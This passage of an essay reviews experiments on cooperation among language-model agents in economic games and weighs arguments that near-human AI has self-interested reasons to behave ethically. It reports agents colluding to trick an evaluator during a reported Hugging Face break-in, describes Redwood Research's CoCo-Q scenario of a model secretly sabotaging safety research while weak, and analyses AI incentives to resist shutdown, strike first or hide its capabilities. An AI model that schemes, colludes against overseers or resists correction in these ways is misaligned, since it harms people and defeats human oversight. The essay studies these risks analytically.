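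Vallinder and Hughes ran this experiment five times with each of three models. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell slightly with GPT-4o and did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Even with Claude, cooperation failed to develop in two of the five runs. In those two, the first generation gave away 44 and 47 per cent of its resources, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the other three. This looks like the tipping point in a stag hunt, though five runs are too few to show where it lies.

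In another version, donors could spend some of their wealth to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude agents did so in 0.06 per cent of encounters and ended up richer than without the option. Gemini agents did so in 14 per cent and ended up much poorer.

It is less clear that cooperation spread because selection favoured it. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so wealth might have risen even if the survivors had been picked at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem and adds a comparison without selection to its own experiment. In the most successful Claude run, the more generous agents were more likely to survive in six of the ten generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. This suggests that generosity gave the Claude agents some advantage, but not a reliable one. Each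 group also consisted of copies of a single model.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the incentive more directly. Nine agents played 36 rounds of a donation game in which a donor could give up 1 unit to give the recipient 5. Each agent was the donor four times. No pair met twice, so no agent could repay a donor directly. In one version, only the recipient knew what the donor had done. In another, the recipient also published a message about it that every agent could read. Agents had instructions to care only about their own long-run payoff.

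The table shows how often donors cooperated, averaged over five runs. Zhu and colleagues distinguish chat models from reasoning models, which are better at working through a problem before they answer.

| Model | Type | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% | 96% |
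| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The reasoning models cooperated when others would hear about it and they had future interactions to protect, and almost never otherwise. This is what we would expect if their reasons for cooperating were instrumental. All the games stopped after 36 rounds, so the last two columns differ only in what the agents had been told about when the games would end.

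Zhu and colleagues also varied how much weight agents gave to later payoffs. A donor is always a recipient in the next round, when a good reputation can earn it 5. If a payoff one round later counts for 0.99 of its value, that help is worth 4.95 now, much more than the 1 the donor gives up by cooperating. If it counts for 0.1, the help is worth 0.5, so cooperating leaves the donor worse off. Agents generally cooperated less when later payoffs counted for less, most clearly among the reasoning models.

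GPT-4o Mini's cooperation was partly habit, since it often gave when nobody else would know. Yet in the game with a known last round, its agents earned 1.92 each per round, while most of the reasoning models' agents earned nothing. GPT-4o Mini's agents benefited from the habit because all their partners shared it.

When gossip was on, the instructions also told donors that the message about them would be permanent and might affect how others treated them, so the agents didn't have to discover that reputation matters. The experiment shows that some models can follow an incentive once they have been told what to want and how reputation works, but not that they would pursue their own payoff without being told to.

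Gossip also worked fairly well when some agents lied. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents compared the gossip with their own experience and so still earned more than the liars. Cooperation dropped sharply when agents could send only a 0 or a 1 with no agreed meaning.

In a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent when DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner played all the buyers and sellers. With GPT-4o Mini, it rose only from 0 to 13 per cent. So the model that cooperated most readily in the donation game was not the most honest seller.

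### Partners, scores and observers

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared three small reasoning models with two small instruction-tuned models. In one test, each model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against fixed strategies, some generous and some designed to exploit it. On average, the reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more with generous partners than with exploitative ones, though the gap ranged from 2 points for Olmo-3-7B to 53 for Qwen3-8B. The instruction-tuned models made no such distinction. One, Llama-3.1-8B, was 28 points more likely to cooperate after its partner had cheated it than after both had cooperated, which makes it easy to exploit.

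Reasoning also led to mistakes. Each player earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player nothing. Qwen3-8B sometimes assumed that its partner would cooperate with probability p and calculated that defecting earned 4p + 1 and cooperating only 3p, so it defected. That is right for a single round but ignores how the partner will respond in later ones. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best choice in one round may not give the best total, Qwen3-8B's gap between generous and exploitative partners rose from 53 to 80 points. The payoffs hadn't changed, so the model had already been able to reciprocate but had failed to account for the effect on later rounds.

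Jung and colleagues had AI models play single rounds with strangers whose public reputation scores ran from −5 to 5. Reasoning models cooperated 53 points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more. People also cooperate more with those who have good records. But this preference is weak evidence that reputation gave the models an incentive to cooperate, because an agent that cared only about its own payoff would defect against any stranger when nobody would find out.

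Varying whether agents are observed tests incentives more directly. Some agents were told that future partners would see their choice, and others that it was anonymous. Observation raised cooperation by 12 points among reasoning models and 4 points among instruction-tuned ones. When their choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a perfect score than against one with a score of 4, as if exploiting a trustworthy partner. But both effects of observation were small, so most of these models' cooperation did not depend on being observed.

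Keeping the same partners raised cooperation among human players but had mixed effects on a language model. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment in which each participant played a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbours at once. They tried nine open models and concentrated on Llama 4, whose average cooperation was closest to the human level. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated 37 per cent of the time with fixed neighbours and 29 per cent when the neighbours kept changing, compared with 29 and 24 per cent for Llama 4. On an irregular network, fixed neighbours raised human cooperation from 32 to 41 per cent but lowered Llama 4's from 36 to 31 per cent.

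Llama 4 agents also differed from one another much less than people. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 7 points for the agents and 17 for people. A group of near-identical agents can match the average human cooperation rate without the mix of cooperators and defectors that many mechanisms of human cooperation act on.

### Contributing when nothing is at stake

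Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of habit in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining savings with probability p. If everyone pays an equal share of 20, each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is 36 when p is 0.1 and 4 when p is 0.9. The group does best by paying nothing when p is below one half and by paying exactly 120 when p is above one half.

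Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In groups of identical models, four of the five paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero, although paying then protected nobody and left them poorer.

The original instructions called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target. Neutral wording made little difference, so those phrases alone don't explain the models' contributions. Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered reduced most models' contributions at zero risk. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

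Most of the models had the relevant knowledge. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which plan earned more, several gave the right answer at each level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly found that models attacked targets they had called out of bounds.

The models also did not adjust to what their partners did. With five partners who never contributed, a model could put in at most 40 of the 120 needed. With five who always contributed the maximum, the pool reached 200 without the model's contribution. Contributing was pointless in both cases, yet every model contributed at least some of the time, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

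Huynh and colleagues' models seem much less responsive to incentives than Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models. The two studies used different games and different instructions. Zhu and colleagues told every agent to be self-interested and far-sighted, while Huynh and colleagues' basic instructions gave no personal goal. Agents deployed as helpful assistants may therefore cooperate by default until someone gives them a reason to weigh the payoffs.

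### How models judge others

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* describes a test of 21 models, none newer than early 2025, on 43,200 short scenarios. In each scenario, one person helped or refused to help another, and the model had to judge the first person as good or bad. With one exception, the models agreed that helping a good recipient is good and refusing to help one is bad.

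The models disagreed about how to treat bad recipients. Most approved of helping them but differed on whether refusing was justified, which placed them between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging, under which helping a bad recipient is also wrong. In a simulated population where everyone used the same rule and shared the same opinions, cooperation reached about 96 per cent of its maximum under stern judging, 75 per cent under simple standing and 51 per cent under image scoring.

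Once individuals formed their own opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's rule produced almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which resembles image scoring, still produced a moderate amount. As the theory predicts, private disagreement can undermine cooperation under rules taken from language models too. The gender and apparent cultural background of the people being judged also affected nearly all the models' verdicts. An agent might earn a good reputation with one model and a bad one with another for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

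When the researchers told models that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring and disapproved more of anyone who refused to help, even with good reason. These experiments measured only how models judge human conduct, so they don't show whether the models would act on such judgements.

### Mistakes, mixed groups and selection

Cooperation might still be beneficial in the long run even if individual agents don't calculate its benefits. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma, 25 of each. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. In simulated groups of 12, strategies that scored higher spread until one attitude had taken over. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, out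 of 500 runs. In the noisy versions, noise reversed 10 per cent of moves.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| If payoffs made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

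Without noise, aggression was a disadvantage. Claude's cooperative strategies earned 2.98 a round against each other, while its aggressive strategies earned 1.89 against the cooperative ones, which retaliated. This supports an instrumental reason to cooperate in long relationships, whatever led the model to write the strategies. But noise removed much of the advantage of cooperating, and noise combined with an aggressive majority removed almost all of it.

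Aggressive majorities also took over more often when the instructions disguised the game as an everyday situation such as a trade negotiation. They did so in 32 to 65 per cent of noiseless runs, compared with 12 to 36 per cent under the original wording. Asking the models to criticise and rewrite their strategies also helped the aggressive strategies. With Claude, aggressive takeovers from an equal start rose from 2 to 23 per cent.

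Huynh and colleagues also put different models in the same group and found that some withheld their last payment, causing otherwise successful groups to fail. If everyone pays exactly 2 a round, the pool reaches its target of 120 only with the last payment, so a single player who keeps back the final 2 leaves it at 118. When p, the chance of losing all savings if the target is missed, is 0.9, that player's expected savings fall from 20 to 2.2, and everyone else's fall to 2. Withholding the payment was a mistake even for a selfish player, so a known last round can end cooperation without anyone gaining from it.

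Which models spread depends on which others they compete with. Within a single group, the agent that contributes least always earns most, so if agents copy the top earner, the smallest contributor takes over. Huynh and colleagues found that in a population of 30, with groups of six drawn at random, the model that contributed exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk, because groups with smaller contributors often failed. Competition between groups can favour cooperators in human societies in the same way.

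This advantage seems to depend on small groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports simulations with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, in which users copied the agents that earned most. Selfish strategies came to dominate larger groups in all three games studied. With groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games. Companies that choose agents by comparing individual results may therefore unintentionally select the less cooperative ones.

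### Agents that read each other's programs

Language models can also write programs that play games on their behalf and let their partners read the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code.

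If a model made mistakes equally often in both directions, 88 per cent accuracy would give Gauthier's p/q a value of about 7, compared with 1.4 in the illustration based on students' conversations. Short programs are therefore much easier to judge than people, but this doesn't show how well a model can judge another model's weights.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of Kimi-K2 agents write programs, play ten rounds, read each other's code and rewrite their own. Each pair went through this cycle ten times. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone (the cooperative agents), and some to deceive where it helped. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types, partly because they wrote defences into their programs.

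The programs used their access to the partner's code surprisingly little. They examined the code most in the first round of writing, then relied increasingly on how the partner had behaved. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Most of the cooperation therefore came from ordinary reciprocity, which does not require access to the partner's code.

Under the replicator dynamics, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. But plain payoff maximisers displaced both in a less familiar game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take the other player's coins. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that tit for tat is easier to program than a good strategy for the coin game, and acknowledge that the models' training text may have included well-known strategies. Either way, success in the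 prisoner's dilemma may not carry over to problems that nobody has written about.

Duclaux and colleagues later found that transparency increases cooperation, but this doesn't settle the question because they studied a fixed set of programs rather than language models writing their own.

### Cooperation outside the games

There is much less evidence from agents doing real tasks, and the best-known case is not reassuring. According to reports cited by Duclaux and colleagues, the agents that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation worked together to trick the evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Reciprocity doesn't easily explain why they ended their runs, since an agent that has done so can't benefit from a returned favour.

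The agents may have shared a goal. If an agent cared more about what the group learned than about finishing its own task, ending its run was no sacrifice by its own standard. Or the agents may have had a habit of helping whoever asked. The reports don't show which, but in either case the agents cooperated with one another while harming people outside the group.

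## Does a near-human AI have reason to behave ethically?

The models in these experiments cooperated partly out of habit and partly because their instructions gave them a reason to. The more general instrumental case is that an AI system has reason to treat people well whatever its goals are. This is most plausible for near-human AI systems, which are about as capable as a person or an organisation and still depend on others for part of what they want. If this is true, it offers some protection when training fails to give a system the goals its developers intended.

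### The argument step by step

The computer scientist DeLesley Hutchins gave a full statement of the argument in *Morality as Cooperation* (December 2024), a three-part essay that extends Curry's theory of human morality to any group of intelligent agents. It has four premises:

1. Several agents interact and can negotiate.
2. They have different goals, and each pursues its own.
3. Cooperation helps with most goals, because it brings things that are useful for almost anything, such as money, computing power and protection from attack.
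4. Agents can declare which moral code they follow, and others can see when they break it.

Hutchins concludes that each agent gains by keeping a moral code that the others also keep. Such a code limits what agents may do, for example by banning killing or requiring them to pay taxes, but leaves them free to want what they like. Hutchins imagines one agent that wants to make paperclips, one that wants profit and one that wants to preserve biodiversity. They will never agree about what matters, but they can agree not to kill or rob each other, and the paperclip maker can buy steel from the profit seeker.

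Hutchins adapts Kant's test of universalisation to choose the rules. An agent starts with selfish judgements about particular acts, so it may welcome a rival's death and regret a trading partner's. It then generalises to a kind of act, such as killing, and asks whether the group would be better or worse off if everyone could do this. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient and uses the patient's organs to save five others fails the test, because people would become too frightened to see a doctor.

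The test shows which rules would benefit a group, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to follow them. A thief can agree that universal theft would be a disaster and still gain from one theft that nobody notices. Hutchins therefore holds that a code must include a duty to detect and punish breaches. The argument relies on enforcement, much like the arguments from reputation and punishment in human societies.

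Hutchins thinks thought experiments are too unreliable to settle the details, so he proposes simulations. Agents would live in a simple world where they could trade, specialise, talk and fight. Each group would have a code written as formal rules, so a computer could detect every breach. The agents would learn to pursue their own goals as well as possible within the code, including by exploiting its loopholes. An evolutionary algorithm would keep and vary the codes of the groups that did best.

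Such simulations could show which rules survive clever, selfish agents. But because the design makes every breach detectable, they would provide little evidence about agents that can cheat in secret. Unless some members were much weaker than the rest, the simulations would also provide little evidence about how powerful AI systems would treat people.

### What the AI needs and who gets the reward

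A near-human AI depends on people to make its chips, maintain its data centres and supply its electricity. It also benefits from the courts and police that protect those data centres. If it destroyed all this, it would soon stop working. In terms of the earlier condition for peace, it would gain much less alone than by cooperating. Hutchins likewise expects AI systems to keep cooperating while people still provide something of economic value, such as maintaining data centres.

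Depending on the economy gives an AI system a strong reason not to wreck it, but a much weaker reason to be honest with any particular person. A system that depends on a power company could still defraud a pensioner if the company never finds out or doesn't care.

The reward for an AI's good conduct may also go to someone else. If Ann is known to be reliable, she gets better partners and keeps what she earns, whereas customers who value a model's reliability pay its developer. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law treats AI systems as property, so their owner is entitled to everything they earn and may delete them at will. A well-behaved model might stay in use longer, but its developer will replace it once a better one is ready. A good reputation therefore does little to advance any goals the model has.

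### Copies and new names

Reputation works only if others can connect an agent with its past conduct. This is difficult when a model has thousands of copies, some of which exist for a single task. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought wrote for AI companies to adapt, leaves open what counts as an individual, which could be the model's weights, one copy with its instructions, or a larger system made of many copies.

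An AI's incentive to cheat depends on whether it cares only about its own payoff or shares a goal with its copies. Suppose a good reputation is worth 20 to each of 1,000 copies, and one copy could gain 100 by cheating, with a one-in-ten chance of discovery. If the copy cares only about its own payoff, its expected loss is 2, so it cheats. If all the copies share a goal and a reputation, the expected loss is 2,000, so it doesn't. A copy that cares only about a task ending today has no reason to protect its reputation, as in the last round of a repeated game.

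People could therefore make reputation more effective by holding every copy of a model responsible for what any of them does. Widespread cheating would also be hard to hide. If 300 copies each cheat once, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being caught, there is a 95 per cent chance that people catch at least one. But shared responsibility also gives copies a reason to conceal each other's misconduct.

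An agent that can cheat under one name and return under another escapes the loss of reputation. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that communities can respond by making newcomers earn trust. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, suppose newcomers must give once before anyone helps them. A cheat who gives once, takes 5 and changes names earns an average of 2 a round, while an established cooperator earns 4 a round.

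The more a cheat could steal, the longer the trial newcomers must go through. If a cheat could steal 50, every newcomer, honest or not, would have to make ten gifts before anyone trusted them. Registering each AI agent under a lasting identity would avoid this waste, but only if people could keep unregistered agents out.

### Who belongs to the group

An AI system that needs partners may not need human ones. Other AI systems can work and exchange information faster than humans. METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that AI agents had cooperated with one another against outsiders.

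Hutchins thinks his argument could fail in seven ways, and he considers a split between AI systems and people the greatest danger to it.

| Condition | Why cooperation fails | Hutchins's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI system dominates | It has no equals to cooperate with | Competing developers and many copies make this unlikely |
| Agents split into rival groups | Each group cooperates only internally | Layers of government, and organisations that cross group boundaries |
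| One agent is far stronger | It can take what it would otherwise buy | Limits on weapons and wealth |
| The state is too strong or too weak | Rulers exploit citizens, or armed gangs fight | Elections, courts and other checks |
| An agent is self-sufficient | It has no need of partners | Economic interdependence |
| Agents lack empathy | They cooperate only while it pays | Perhaps build empathy in |
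| The group excludes the weak | Its code doesn't protect them | Make the group as large as is practical |

Several of these replies depend on institutions that someone has to enforce. This is easier among humans, because a few people acting together can overpower even the strongest person. Hutchins also notes that a killer can't usually take over his victim's ability to work, whereas a country that conquers another gains its land and factories. An AI system that seized a data centre could likewise use the computers to become more powerful. Limits on power must therefore be in place before a system is strong enough to ignore them.

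The last condition is the hardest. Universalisation can't show that people belong to the group, because an agent has to decide who the members are before it can ask what would happen if they all acted the same way. If only AI systems count, a rule that lets them take farmland for data centres might pass. Hutchins compares this to how people treat animals that they neither keep nor eat, many of which are in steep decline. He admits that he can't derive a wider group from first principles, so on his argument people would be in the position of Hume's creatures once AI systems no longer need them.

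### Good conduct while weak

Nick Bostrom described a related problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system that plans to seize power has reason to behave well while it is too weak to succeed, so its good conduct during that time doesn't show that it is safe. If a benevolent system and a patient, hostile one would both be certain to behave well during that time, someone who starts out thinking the two are equally likely should still think so after a million good deeds.

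*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, illustrates this with a story set in 2028. A model called CoCo-Q would love to dominate the future but knows an attempt would fail. It does most of what its developer asks, sabotages safety research where nobody is likely to notice, and finds security flaws that it decides not to exploit. The developer sees no major incident, so it deploys a more capable successor, CoCo-R, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover.

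CoCo-Q follows the instrumental argument correctly. It cooperates as long as cooperation serves its goals, and would stop if it expected a takeover to succeed. So even if developers could prove that near-human AI has good reason to behave ethically, they would learn little about what the same system would do with more power.

Good conduct is better evidence of benevolence when a system turns down a real chance to seize power. But nobody can safely arrange such a chance, and a system that recognises a simulated one may decline it only because it is simulated. Bad conduct is more informative, because a system that misbehaves while people can still stop it at least gives them a warning.

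### Contracts, property and the gains from trade

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI systems the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or their property, so that the systems gain more from peace. Without these rights, they argue, a company might gain by shutting down or retraining a system whose goals only partly match the company's, and the system might foresee this and gain by preventing it. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. In each cell of the payoff table, people's payoff comes first.

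| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they make the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Threats of punishment would add little, because the AI already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, since the winner of a conflict might leave no court to enforce it.

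Courts can enforce small contracts, however. Suppose an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time, and each side gains 3 from the deal. After 1,667 such deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a successful attack. Both then have reason to keep the peace so they can go on trading.

Salib and Goldstein leave out the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more deals. This is too optimistic. If a gain one deal later is worth *d* times as much as a gain now, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If *d* is 0.999, trading forever is worth only 3,000. An AI system that expects its developer to replace it soon will also give later deals less weight. The argument works better if each deal is large compared with what an attack could win. If each deal brought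 30, *d* would only need to exceed 0.994.

Even if trade is worth more than a successful attack, the two sides are still in a stag hunt, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to the AI, it should trade if it thinks the chance that people will too is more than one in six. If trade is worth only 6,000, that chance must be more than one in two. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting rights early, while people could still dominate AI systems and take everything they produce. By giving up some of that value, people would show that they intended to cooperate.

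### When people have less to sell

Trade can continue only if people have something to offer, but they don't need to be better than AI at anything. Suppose an AI system could repair a server using an hour of computing time that would otherwise earn it 1,000, and a technician would do the job for 300. The AI gains 700 by hiring her, even if it would have done the repair better. Economists call this comparative advantage.

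The argument fails if supporting the technician uses up whatever the AI most needs. An AI that is short of advanced chips can gain by employing her, because she doesn't need chips to live. But an AI that is short of energy might prefer to do the work itself and take the energy she needs. Even when hiring her is profitable, the argument holds only if the AI expects to gain more from peace than from seizing what people own. Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to trade.

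Property rights could bring that point closer, since a system could spend its earnings on computing power or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as reporting how the system uses its computing power and not improving itself without human oversight. They think rights to privacy and unlimited copying would make people less safe. They also suggest preparing a way to cripple advanced chip production if AI attacked, which might hurt AI much more than people.

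These measures could prolong the period in which AI gains from cooperating. But fines and bans work only while a system can't hide its actions or defy the courts. The proposal is therefore better suited to keeping near-human AI peaceful than to controlling a system that has already surpassed human abilities.

### Promises that an AI could believe

A system like CoCo-Q is too weak to take over but might still help people avoid a later takeover. Redwood Research proposes paying such systems to reveal their real goals, stop sabotaging research or report security flaws. The money would go to a foundation whose trustees represented the system's interests. Most of it would probably stay there until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

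The system wouldn't need feelings for this to work. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that AI systems need only act as though they can make deals (*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*).

However, the AI would need to believe that people would keep their promise. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of seizing all future resources, and people offer it 3 per cent of them for its help. If it thinks there is an even chance that they will keep their promise, the offer has an expected value of 1.5 per cent, so it accepts. If it puts the chance at one in five, the expected value is only 0.6 per cent, and it does better by waiting to seize power. People could offer more, but Redwood Research warns that an implausibly generous offer might make the AI suspicious.

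AI systems have good reason to be suspicious of people. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control much of what a system sees and remembers, and often test it in invented situations. These tests help people decide whether to trust a model, but they also give it reason to distrust them. Forethought adds that no law protects AI systems from fraud.

*Being honest with AIs* suggests three remedies. Companies could promise not to deceive AI systems about deals, which would mean no longer running tests with fake offers. They could mark certain statements with a special string of text and never lie when using it. They could also compensate a system that was harmed because it helped people, especially if they had deceived it.

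Forethought's draft policy details the second idea. Only designated staff could use the special markers. The company would filter them out of everyone else's messages, log each use and publish a quarterly report on whether it had followed the policy. It would also include discussion of the policy in its training data, so that models could learn about it.

A company that chooses the training data could still invent such a record, or leave out evidence of its own lies. Forethought thinks it plausible that advanced models could tell real discussions from invented ones, but models would still have to take the record partly on trust. Outside assessors could help by checking a company's promises to its models as well as the models.

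Compensation also has limits. A commenter on *Being honest with AIs* notes that an AI company probably couldn't repay a system for giving up an 80 per cent chance of world takeover. A reader of *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* worries that companies would damage human credibility by making long-term promises, which they may not have the power to keep.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritising deals that people can verifiably complete soon. This seems sensible for the same reason that strangers might hand over goods bit by bit. If people promised an AI system some computing time and delivered it the same day, later systems would have a real example to consider. But a record of keeping small promises is only weak evidence that people would keep a very large one.

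### How long the argument holds

AI systems can pass through the near-human range quickly. By late 2026, the best ones had already overtaken most people in some fields, including much of mathematics. If the argument held only until a system first surpassed people at something, it would already be ceasing to apply.

An AI system that surpasses people in mathematics still needs them to build and run power stations. It can therefore have reason to cooperate until it no longer needs people for anything essential, which could be long after it first outperforms them at something. But if it becomes able to win a conflict with people before it can manage without them, it might force them to work for it instead of trading with them.

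Conflict could also start before AI becomes stronger than humans, if both sides can see that it will. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and leave the rest to the winner, with each side equally likely to win. Each side would expect to get 40 per cent by fighting, so both would prefer an equal split, which gives them 50 per cent each.

Now suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year. It could then expect 72 per cent from a war, so it would refuse any peace that gave people more than 28 per cent. People would do better to fight now, when they could expect 40 per cent. The AI can foresee this, which gives it a reason to strike first or conceal how fast it is improving. A promise to keep the equal split would prevent the war only if people had grounds to believe that the AI would still honour it once it was stronger.

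### Prudence or care

People would have such grounds if they could verify that the AI cared about them for their own sake. An AI that cares will sometimes act differently from one that behaves ethically only because that serves its other goals.

| Situation | Ethical because it pays | Cares about people |
|---|---|---|
| People are watching and can respond | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| Nobody will find out | Cheats if it gains by doing so | Behaves well |
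| It no longer needs people | Attacks if it gains by doing so | Behaves well |

One major advantage of the prudent AI is that developers don't need to know how to give it good values. If it has picked up a strange goal by accident, incentives can still influence it as long as people can help or hinder that goal. By contrast, developers who try to train a system to care may instead get one that pleases its grader, and the two may look alike as long as the grader is present.

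If the training succeeds, though, only the AI that cares stays safe as its abilities grow, because becoming stronger lets a system get away with more but need not change what it wants. The AI that cares would also have a reason to remain benevolent, as Ann did when she no longer needed partners.

The AI would have to care about the right things. A system that cared about people's health but not their freedom might take over their lives for their own good, and greater ability would make this mistake worse. Hutchins also warns that systems that lose their concern for others may outcompete those that keep it. He notes that empathy has survived among humans, probably because people avoid and punish those who lack it. As in Frank's model, this protection depends on people being able to tell who lacks empathy.

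Developers can use incentives while they are still learning how to instil and check good values. In some cases, a prudent AI might have reason to let them change its values. For example, it might expect its developer to shut it down because of its goals, but to let it spend a tenth of its computing time on them if it also came to care about people. Accepting the change would then serve its present goals better than being shut down. This is Gauthier's argument applied to a machine, and it has the same weakness, because a system that can fake the change gets the computing time without caring about anyone.
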